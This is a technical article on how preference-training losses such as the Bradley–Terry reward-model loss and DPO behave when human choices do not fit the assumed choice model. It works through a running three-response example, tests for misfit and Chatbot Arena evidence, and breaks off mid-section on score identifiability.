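# Judging preference training losses when the assumed human choice model is wrong

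## Preference training and the choice model it assumes

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. This usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal answer or grade one on a fixed scale. Learning from them requires a loss, a function that measures how badly a model's predictions match the recorded choices. The usual losses assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response one hidden score and uses the difference between two scores to set the odds that a person picks one response over the other.

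People may not choose the way the choice model assumes. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. A loss based on a misspecified choice model can still have a minimum, so training still produces scores, or a language model, that look like any others. Judging these results first requires knowing exactly which assumptions the loss is based on.

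### Comparisons and scores

A record in a preference dataset has three parts: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt is a request for the name of the South African president. One model responded "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second response. The record contains no grade, no reason for the choice, and no measure of how much better the chosen response was.

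The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing scale. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The link function $\sigma$ is an increasing function that turns a score difference into a choice probability. Here it is the logistic function, so the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores for that prompt.

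Ernst Zermelo proposed the Bradley–Terry formula for rating chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations, of which the random-utility derivation matters most here. Suppose each response has a true utility $u$, but when choosing, the annotator perceives $u + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (the lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the utilities as scores.

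In 1967, Thompson and Singh offered a psychological explanation for Gumbel noise. If a sensation is the strongest of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards the Gumbel or one of two related distributions, all of which lead to the Bradley–Terry model. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, the noise is Gaussian and the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose link is the cumulative normal curve. Readers need not take either explanation very seriously. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. More importantly, both models assume that the noise behaves in the same way whichever two responses the annotator compares.

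### The reward-model loss

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the estimated score. To train it, developers pick the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a record in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost has probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for that record:

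$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, training is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$, with no intercept. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep reinforcement learning. In that study, contractors compared video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

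If 70% of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the average loss over their records is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which corresponds to a score gap $d$ of about 0.85. Some score gap fits any vote split on a single pair, so a dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contradict the Bradley–Terry model as long as the scores for each prompt can be set freely. A dataset with three responses per prompt can contradict it, because the three pairs have three vote splits but only two independent score gaps.

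### From scores to a policy

The scores are a means to an end. Developers want a policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback they train the policy to earn high reward while keeping it near a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

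Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The solution has a closed form. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra shows that the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not involve $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi_r$: the reference policy, tilted towards responses with high scores.

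Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this equation backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. It cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

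$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(y_w) - s_\pi(y_l)\big), \qquad s_\pi(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO remains in use, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that run it between supervised fine-tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning. DPO uses the policy itself as the reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score, and makes the same assumption about human choice.

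### Four assumptions

That assumption is really a bundle of four, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The choice model assumes that every response has a single score and that the odds of a choice depend only on the two responses' scores. Even one annotator's choices can violate this assumption. For example, she might judge on accuracy, brevity and tone, and pick whichever response wins on two of the three. If the responses rank X, Y, Z on accuracy, Y, Z, X on brevity, and Z, X, Y on tone, she will pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No three scores can match these choices, because if X scores higher than Y and Y scores higher than Z, X must also score higher than Z.

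The model can also fail in less dramatic ways. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) considers annotators with limited time, for whom the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the pair receives. A near-even vote may then mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one contains a serious error that hardly anyone noticed. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a small score gap. This is harmless if every pair receives the same attention, because the scores are only rescaled, but if attention varies from pair to pair, generally no set of scores will fit.

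The link may also differ from the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues assumed in training that 10% of answers were random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is far better. If three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0 and annotators behave this way, they choose the better response in each pair with a gap of 2 with probability 84%. A Bradley–Terry model that fits both of these pairs must predict 97% for the gap of 4, but the true probability is 93% and could never exceed 95%, however wide the gap. The logistic curve is wrong here even though all annotators share the same scores. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, therefore keeps the scores and leaves the link unknown, arguing that a wrong link can bias the rewards and misdirect the policy.

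The loss also pools everyone's answers as though all annotators had the same utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions assistant that learns from its users, most of whom come from high-income families and do not care to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using numbers invented here, that general advice has a utility of 2 for 80% of users, while grant information and small talk each have a utility of 0. For the other 20%, grant information has a utility of 4 and the rest 0. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the pooled votes, general advice beats grant information 71% of the time, grant information beats small talk 60% of the time, and general advice beats small talk 80% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two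 figures imply 78% for the third. Few datasets could reveal this misfit of about two percentage points, and the pooled votes barely show that a fifth of users badly need the information the assistant will learn to leave out.

Finally, the trained network may be unable to express people's scores even if people choose exactly as the choice model prescribes. A reward model whose features are identical for a sound proof and a subtly broken one must give both the same score. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for DPO, in which a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. With a uniform reference policy, the implied scores are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a common constant. Any $\theta$ that scores the first response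 above the third therefore scores the second below it by the same amount. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the first two responses should both score above the third, but no value of $\theta$ achieves this. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Language models have far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so they cannot represent every distribution, and Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can then favour an inferior response even with unlimited clean data.

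### Three responses that no scores fit

The following example provides one set of numbers for comparing losses. A, B and C are responses to the same prompt, and annotators see the three pairs equally often. The table gives the true choice probability for each pair and, in the last column, the probability that the Bradley–Terry model implies from the other two pairs.

| Pair | True probability | Log-odds | Required by the other two pairs |
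|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, so the preferences form a ranking with no cycle. But the Bradley–Terry model also requires odds to multiply along a chain, a condition that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Good. The odds of A over B are 11 to 9 and those of B over C are 9 to 1, so under the model the odds of A over C should be 11 to 1, but they are 3 to 2.

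Switching to another increasing link would not make scores fit the example. If A beats B more than half the time, A has the higher score. The gap between A and C is therefore wider than the gap between B and C, so any increasing link must make A beat C at least 90% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, call the general condition strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that when A beats B and B beats C, the probability of A over C is at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. The example violates this condition because the probability of A over C is 0.60, while that of B over C is 0.90.

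Such numbers could arise if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose B and C are two drafts of the same short explanation, with an obvious slip in C, while A is a long worked answer that is somewhat better but tedious to check. Nearly everyone sees the difference between B and C, but comparisons with A are close to a coin toss. The moderate utility model of Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon covers this case. As *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) presents it, the probability of a choice depends on the utility difference divided by a distance between the two options. With a logistic link, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and distances of 4.98 between A and B, 4.93 between A and C, and 0.455 between B and C reproduce the table. In this family of models, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes, the majority always prefers the option with higher utility, so A is the best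 response.

The same table also fits a population of perfectly consistent people who disagree. It gives exactly the same three probabilities if 45% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 5% rank them B, A, C. In this population it is much less clear that A is best, since 40% of people rank it last and only 10% rank B last. Because the choice probabilities are identical under both explanations, no number of anonymous votes on these pairs can distinguish them.

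### What the loss can still deliver

When the choice model is wrong, developers can judge the result of minimising the loss only against a target, which is the quantity they want to learn. The target might be the majority order, which ranks A above B. It might be each response's average win rate against the others, which ranks B above A, at 0.675 to 0.575. Or it might be average utility, which the table does not determine because votes do not show how strongly the people in the disagreeing population feel.

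All the losses above define M-estimators, which are estimators that minimise an average loss over the data. Maximum likelihood estimators are one kind, and they include those defined by the reward-model loss and the DPO loss. An estimator is consistent for a target if it approaches that target as the data grow, so the same estimator can be consistent for one target but not for another.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the trained class can express the scores, the minimiser of the expected loss reproduces the true choice probability of essentially every pair that the data cover. But a correct choice model does not guarantee that the scores are worth learning. The paper also proves that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly whenever, for each prompt, one source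 generates the chosen response and another independently generates the rejected one. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two sources' probabilities. Part of the OLMo 3 data looks much like this, with 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B generated the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one. If the two models generated their responses independently and nobody filtered the pairs afterwards, the Bradley–Terry model holds by construction, and the score measures how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one. Testing the Bradley–Terry model cannot show whether that score tracks quality.

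When the choice model is wrong, the estimator generally still converges as data accumulate, to what statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter. For A, B and C, the response that comes first in the majority order is not the one with the highest average win rate, and the scores given by the pseudo-true parameter can put only one of them on top.

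## Checking whether human choices fit the assumed model

The misfit is easy to see for A, B and C because the table lists the true probability of every choice. Developers have only votes, and if each prompt has just two responses, no amount of data can show whether the Bradley–Terry model holds.

A third response helps only if annotators compare all three pairs. Xing proves that scores that reproduce the log-odds exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses. If annotators compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the comparisons form no loop, and such scores always exist.

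A real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so it cannot set every score independently and can fit badly even with two responses per prompt. But the poor fit may then come from the network rather than the assumed choice model, and we cannot tell which from the data.

### Triangle-curl

Where loops exist, the sum around them also measures how badly the choice model fails. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, build their measure from the smallest loop, a triangle. Write $f(y,y')$ for the true log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ at a given prompt. The curl of three responses is

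$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1).$$

If $f$ is a difference of scores, the curl of every triangle is zero, because each score enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the curl of every triangle is zero, $f$ is a difference of scores. To show this, we can choose any response $y_0$ and define each response's score as its log-odds against $y_0$. Because the triangle formed by $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ has zero curl, $f(y,y')$ equals the difference between the scores of $y$ and $y'$.

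Triangle-curl, written $\mathcal{I}$, is the average squared curl over prompts and over triples of responses drawn independently from the same distribution. Squaring keeps positive and negative curls from cancelling. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Wills and colleagues also split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a residual. A response's score in this split is its average log-odds against a randomly drawn response. In the running example, where the draw is uniform over all three responses, including the one being scored, the scores are 0.20 for A, 0.67 for B and −0.87 for C. The table shows the split, up to rounding.

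| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.07 | 0.66 |
| Sum | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |

The residual is the same on every side of the triangle when the sides are taken in order around it. Removing it reverses the majority's preference for A over B, because the score part puts B above A.

The residual also limits how low the loss can go for a model that predicts choices from scores. The excess loss is the average logistic loss minus the lowest value any predictor could reach, including predictors that use no scores. The second derivative of the logistic loss is never above 1/4, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds adds at most $e^2/8$ to the excess loss. The mean square of the residual is $\mathcal{I}/3$, so the best unrestricted scores have an excess loss of at most $\mathcal{I}/24$. A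 network too small to express the score part adds a second term to this upper bound.

If every true and predicted probability lies between some $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$. A larger network can shrink the second term of the upper bound, but it cannot bring the excess loss below this lower bound.

For A, B and C the squared curl is 3.97. Three responses drawn uniformly are all different 2/9 of the time, and a triple with a repeated response has zero curl, so $\mathcal{I}$ is about 0.88. The structural term of the upper bound is then about 0.037 nats (a nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). With $\delta$ at 0.1, the lower bound guarantees only about 0.0015 nats. Solving directly for the best scores gives an excess loss of about 0.026 nats, on top of about 0.61 that no predictor can avoid because votes vary, so the training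 loss alone would give a developer no reason to suspect a problem.

Using triangle-curl as a practical check requires an estimator, which Wills and colleagues leave to future research. One difficulty is that their theory excludes choices that everyone makes the same way, because the log-odds are then infinite. Another is that sampling noise makes the squared curl of observed vote shares positive even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

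By a rough calculation, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 40 independent votes on each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the curl of 1.99 in the running example. In the college-admissions example, where the pooled votes hide a serious need, the curl is only about 0.14 in size, and the same test needs about 6,300 votes on each pair. A larger curl makes the misfit easier to detect, but the curl's size can be a poor guide to how much harm the misfit does.

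### What the origin of the pairs can settle

If a developer knows that the chosen and rejected responses came from two independent sources, no test is needed, because Pukdee and colleagues prove that the choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove the converse, that if choice probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent sources would produce exactly those probabilities.

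The reason is short. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the two sources' distributions. The dataset contains "A chosen, B rejected" with probability $p_+(A)\,p_-(B)$ and the reverse with probability $p_+(B)\,p_-(A)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds

$$\frac{p_+(A)/p_-(A)}{p_+(B)/p_-(B)},$$

which is a ratio of one number for A to one number for B, and that is all the Bradley–Terry model requires. In the other direction, take any scores and any distribution for the rejected responses, and make the distribution of chosen responses proportional to $p_-(y)\,e^{r(y)}$.

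The theorem also helps tell harmless filters from harmful ones, because only the ratio of the two orders matters. Dropping pairs whose responses have similar lengths removes both orders equally, so the ratio stays the same and the model still holds. Keeping a pair only when a judge agrees with its label removes one order but not the other, which generally breaks the model.

The check works in only one direction. Dependence between chosen and rejected responses is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it may come from the comparison distribution. If a developer always pairs long answers with long answers, the length of the chosen answer predicts the length of the rejected one, even when annotators' choices follow the model exactly.

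### Formal tests and their power

When annotators supply the labels, a developer has to test the votes themselves. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) study how small a departure from the Bradley–Terry model any test can reliably detect in the worst case. They measure the departure roughly by the typical gap between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. With $n$ items and $k$ independent votes on every pair, the smallest detectable gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, so quadrupling either the items or the votes per pair halves it.

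The test needs at least two votes per pair. To estimate a squared gap, it must estimate the square of a choice probability $p$, which it does from how often two votes on the same pair agree. A single vote is scored as 0 or 1, so it equals its own square and cannot separate $p$ from $p^2$. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so the test cannot be used on them.

The same paper shows that a departure proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough to make the ranking from its fitting method differ from the ranking by average win rate. With a fixed number of votes per pair, the smallest detectable departure shrinks at the same rate, so a departure near the limit of detection may be large enough to change a ranking.

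*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to any model in which a chosen link function turns a score difference into a probability. The test fits scores to half the votes, then uses the other half to estimate the squared gap between the true probabilities and the fitted ones. It rejects the model if the estimate exceeds a threshold set by simulating data that follow the model. If the test rejects the model with a logistic link, either the link is wrong or no scores exist. If it also rejects the model with a cumulative normal link, the absence of scores is the more likely explanation, though some third link might still fit. A clear violation of strong stochastic transitivity, like the one in the running example, rules out every increasing link.

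Makur and Singh ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. They started with the models that appeared most often and added more, splitting the votes at random many times. About 10% of the splits gave a statistic above the threshold with few models, and about 60% did with 21. Some of this misfit may come from the order of the answers rather than their quality. Makur and Singh treated "model X shown first, Y second" and the reverse as separate comparisons, so a habit of favouring the first answer would also count against the choice model.

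In reward modelling, the items are the responses to a single prompt, and there may be only three or four of them, in which case the gain from large $n$ disappears. A developer could add up the statistic over thousands of prompts, but scores fitted to a few votes contain errors that raise the statistic at every prompt. These errors do not average out, so the threshold would have to come from a simulation with the same number of prompts and votes.

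### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Xing finds that the log-odds in Arena votes fail to cancel around loops by more than sampling noise can explain, but a failed test like this does not show which comparisons caused the failure. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old prediction about which comparisons are likely to do so. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than the scores imply. When the options are very different, taste affects the choice more.

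The study uses 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, the authors classified each pair of models: versions of one model, sizes within one generation, models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier $k$ on the score difference,

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j),$$

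with $k$ fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs. This design avoids a trap. With a free multiplier for every pair the model could fit almost anything, but with three multipliers, tied to facts about the models' origins, it can fail.

With ties left out, the multipliers were 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of one model (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). The intervals come from resampling whole model families. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. As an example of two sizes, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%.

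Comparing direct results with those implied by shared opponents is a version of the triangle check, and Bakshi and colleagues ran it on all the pairs they could. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds matched the implied ones almost exactly, with a slope of 0.99. The slope was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model and 1.10 for models from the same lab. So the Bradley–Terry model does well on average for most of the leaderboard but fails for related models.

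It is less clear how far to trust the 1.37 figure. It is based on 17 pairs of versions, and it falls to 1.21 when the analysis keeps every tie. A smaller release with votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these estimates differ clearly from 1, but each is uncertain on its own. The size and same-lab multipliers hardly change with how the analysis handles ties.

A correction with six extra parameters lets both the multiplier and the frequency of ties depend on how closely two models are related. On held-out votes from the main dataset, it lowered the loss by about 0.1%, nearly all of it from predicting ties better. Plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved that error. When it was applied to the later release without refitting, the gain in predicting wins and losses was too small to distinguish from zero.

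The ranking barely moved. Its rank correlation with the original was 0.9999, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the order. A reader who only wants to know which model ranks higher can ignore the misfit, but a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should collect direct votes between the two. In the paper's simulations, about 260 such votes gave the win rate to within three percentage points.

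The running example is an exaggerated version of the same pattern, with B and C as the near-copies. But its three responses get equal numbers of comparisons, so there is no large set of unrelated pairs to keep the order stable.

Reward-model training often compares two samples from the same policy, which are about as closely related as two responses can be. It is an open question whether the Arena effect carries over to these comparisons. An Arena score describes a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, and some of the Arena effect may come from pooling prompts or voters. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at human comparisons of summaries. Pairs from the same policy had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone.

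### Cycles

Cycles, in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A, are a poor test of the Bradley–Terry model, even though the most familiar objection to scores is that people's preferences may be circular. The model's own randomness also produces cycles. Suppose three different annotators each vote on a different one of the three pairs. If every vote is a coin toss, a quarter of triples form a cycle, and the Bradley–Terry model can produce any rate up to that.

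The model does require the two directions of a cycle to be equally likely, because the ratio of their probabilities is $e$ raised to the curl. In the running example, the cycle A over B over C over A has probability $0.55 \times 0.90 \times 0.40$, or 19.8%, and the reverse has probability 2.7%. The total of 22.5% is below the coin-toss rate and would not look suspicious, yet the first direction is more than seven times as likely as the second. Detecting this imbalance requires repeated votes on the same three responses.

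An annotator who ranks all three responses at once cannot produce a cycle. Perfectly consistent annotators who disagree with each other would therefore show no cycles in their individual rankings, even when their pooled votes violate the Bradley–Terry model.

Psychologists mostly look for cycles in the underlying choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, X beats Z at least half the time. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence of violations of this weak condition but plenty for the strong one. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. Even individual cases are contested. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging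 study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that the study's index of intransitivity is not based on a quantitative model of choice, and they reclassify its participants using two such models. The typical failure in people therefore looks more like the running example than like a cycle.

Games differ from annotation because players can pick a strategy to suit the opponent, which an annotator reading two answers has no reason to do. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) fitted matches in the strategy game StarCraft II with a model that allows violations of transitivity. In their best predictive model, more than 70% of triples of players violated a strong form of transitivity.

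Many preference labels now come from language models, and these labels do contain cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two models judge answers to the same instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4% to 8% of instructions produced a cycle among three answers, most often when the models that wrote them were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, 21% to 23% did, regardless of which models wrote the answers. This is not far from the rate expected from coin tosses, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the weaker judge could not detect differences in quality and relied on biases such as the order of the answers. When the judgments were averaged over instructions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, no cycles among the models remained.

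*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that deleting cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and argues that this suggests most cycles are noise. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because deleting cycles also removes contradictory votes on close pairs, which could help even if some of the cycles were real.

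*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on cyclic preference data, but this is weaker evidence of cyclic human choices than it looks. The cycles come from switching the criterion from one pair to the next in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria, and no annotator made cyclic choices.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three policies. The first outputs 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7, and the larger number is always preferred. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The outputs themselves are perfectly ordered, so a cycle among policies does not prove that there is a cycle among responses. Pooling people's preferences can also create a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. *Statistical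 Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when preferences are drawn at random, a majority cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

### Choices that fit the model for the wrong reason

Votes can pass all of these checks and still be misleading. Xing points out that a systematic liking for concise answers or familiar formats adds an amount to each response's score. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores combine the quality of a response with how much people like its length or format.

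When people compare stretches of behaviour, such as the short video clips in Christiano and colleagues' study, researchers usually assume that each stretch's score is the sum of the rewards earned during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

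Suppose two clips of a robot start from a position where the best play would earn 10 points. In the first, the robot earns nothing but ends where it can still earn 10, so its regret is 0. In the second, it earns 1 point but ends where it can earn only 2 more, so its regret is 7. The second clip has the higher summed reward but also the higher regret, so the two measures predict different choices. In a simple delivery game whose rewards the experimenters had set, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

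Outside such an experiment, nobody knows the rewards, and the votes may not be enough to determine whether people compare summed rewards or regrets. If choice probabilities depend on the difference between two regrets through a logistic link, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with negative regret as the score. When actions have predictable effects, negative regret is also a sum over steps. Each step contributes the action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one at that point. A network trained to find rewards will fit these advantages just as readily.

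In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues (2023) find that mistaking advantage for reward often does little damage if training avoids one specific pitfall, but that picking the action with the highest advantage would be easier and better. The distinction between advantage and reward disappears when a language model writes a single answer to a prompt, because nothing follows the answer and both responses start from the same place. It matters in longer conversations, where a clarifying question may have little value in itself but greatly improve what comes next.

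*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people choose according to regret and trains a policy without a separate reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's choices closer to an assumed model. They showed participants the quantities behind the model, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three interventions moved choices towards the intended model, so a preference dataset partly reflects how the developer collected it.

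## Working out what a misspecified loss converges to

Even when annotators' choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted scores usually converge as data accumulate. Peter Huber in 1967 and Halbert White in 1982 worked out what such estimates converge to, and we can calculate this limit for A, B and C. The limit depends on how often annotators saw each pair as well as on their preferences.

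### The limit of an average loss

Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on a record $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average over $n$ records,

$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta).$$

For any fixed $\theta$, this average approaches the expected loss $L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(z;\theta)]$ by the law of large numbers. The expectation is over the process that actually produces the records, whether or not the assumed choice model describes it. The natural guess is that $\hat\theta$, the minimiser of $L_n$, approaches the minimiser of $L$, which is called the pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$.

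The guess is right under two conditions. One is uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between $L_n$ and $L$ over all values of $\theta$ shrinks to zero. Without it, $L_n$ could always have a misleading dip somewhere, in a place that moves as the data grow. If the largest gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$L(\hat\theta) \le L_n(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \le L_n(\theta^*) + \varepsilon \le L(\theta^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

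The middle step holds because $\hat\theta$ minimises $L_n$, and the outer steps replace one loss with the other, each adding $\varepsilon$. So the expected loss at $\hat\theta$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of its minimum. The other condition is that $L$ has a single minimiser, $\theta^*$, and stays clearly above its minimum away from it. A parameter with nearly the lowest loss must then lie near $\theta^*$.

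The argument does not assume that the model is right, though if it is, $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Harmon and Hoff (2018), in *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals*, explain that when the model is wrong, maximum likelihood estimates the member of the assumed family closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also argue that this pseudo-true parameter is worth estimating, since a straight line fitted to a curved relationship still measures the overall linear association. It is harder to say what a pseudo-true Bradley–Terry score measures.

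### Scores without a limit

Both conditions can fail for preference losses. Uniqueness fails because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The remedy is to fix the origin, either by setting one score to zero or by making the scores sum to zero, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. This is enough only if the comparisons connect all the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, the data don't determine how high A and B score relative to C and D.

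Weak connectivity causes a milder version of the same problem. Pukdee and colleagues measure how strongly the comparisons connect the scores, and in their simulations accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was weak. Pairing good responses only with very easy or very hard alternatives weakened connectivity.

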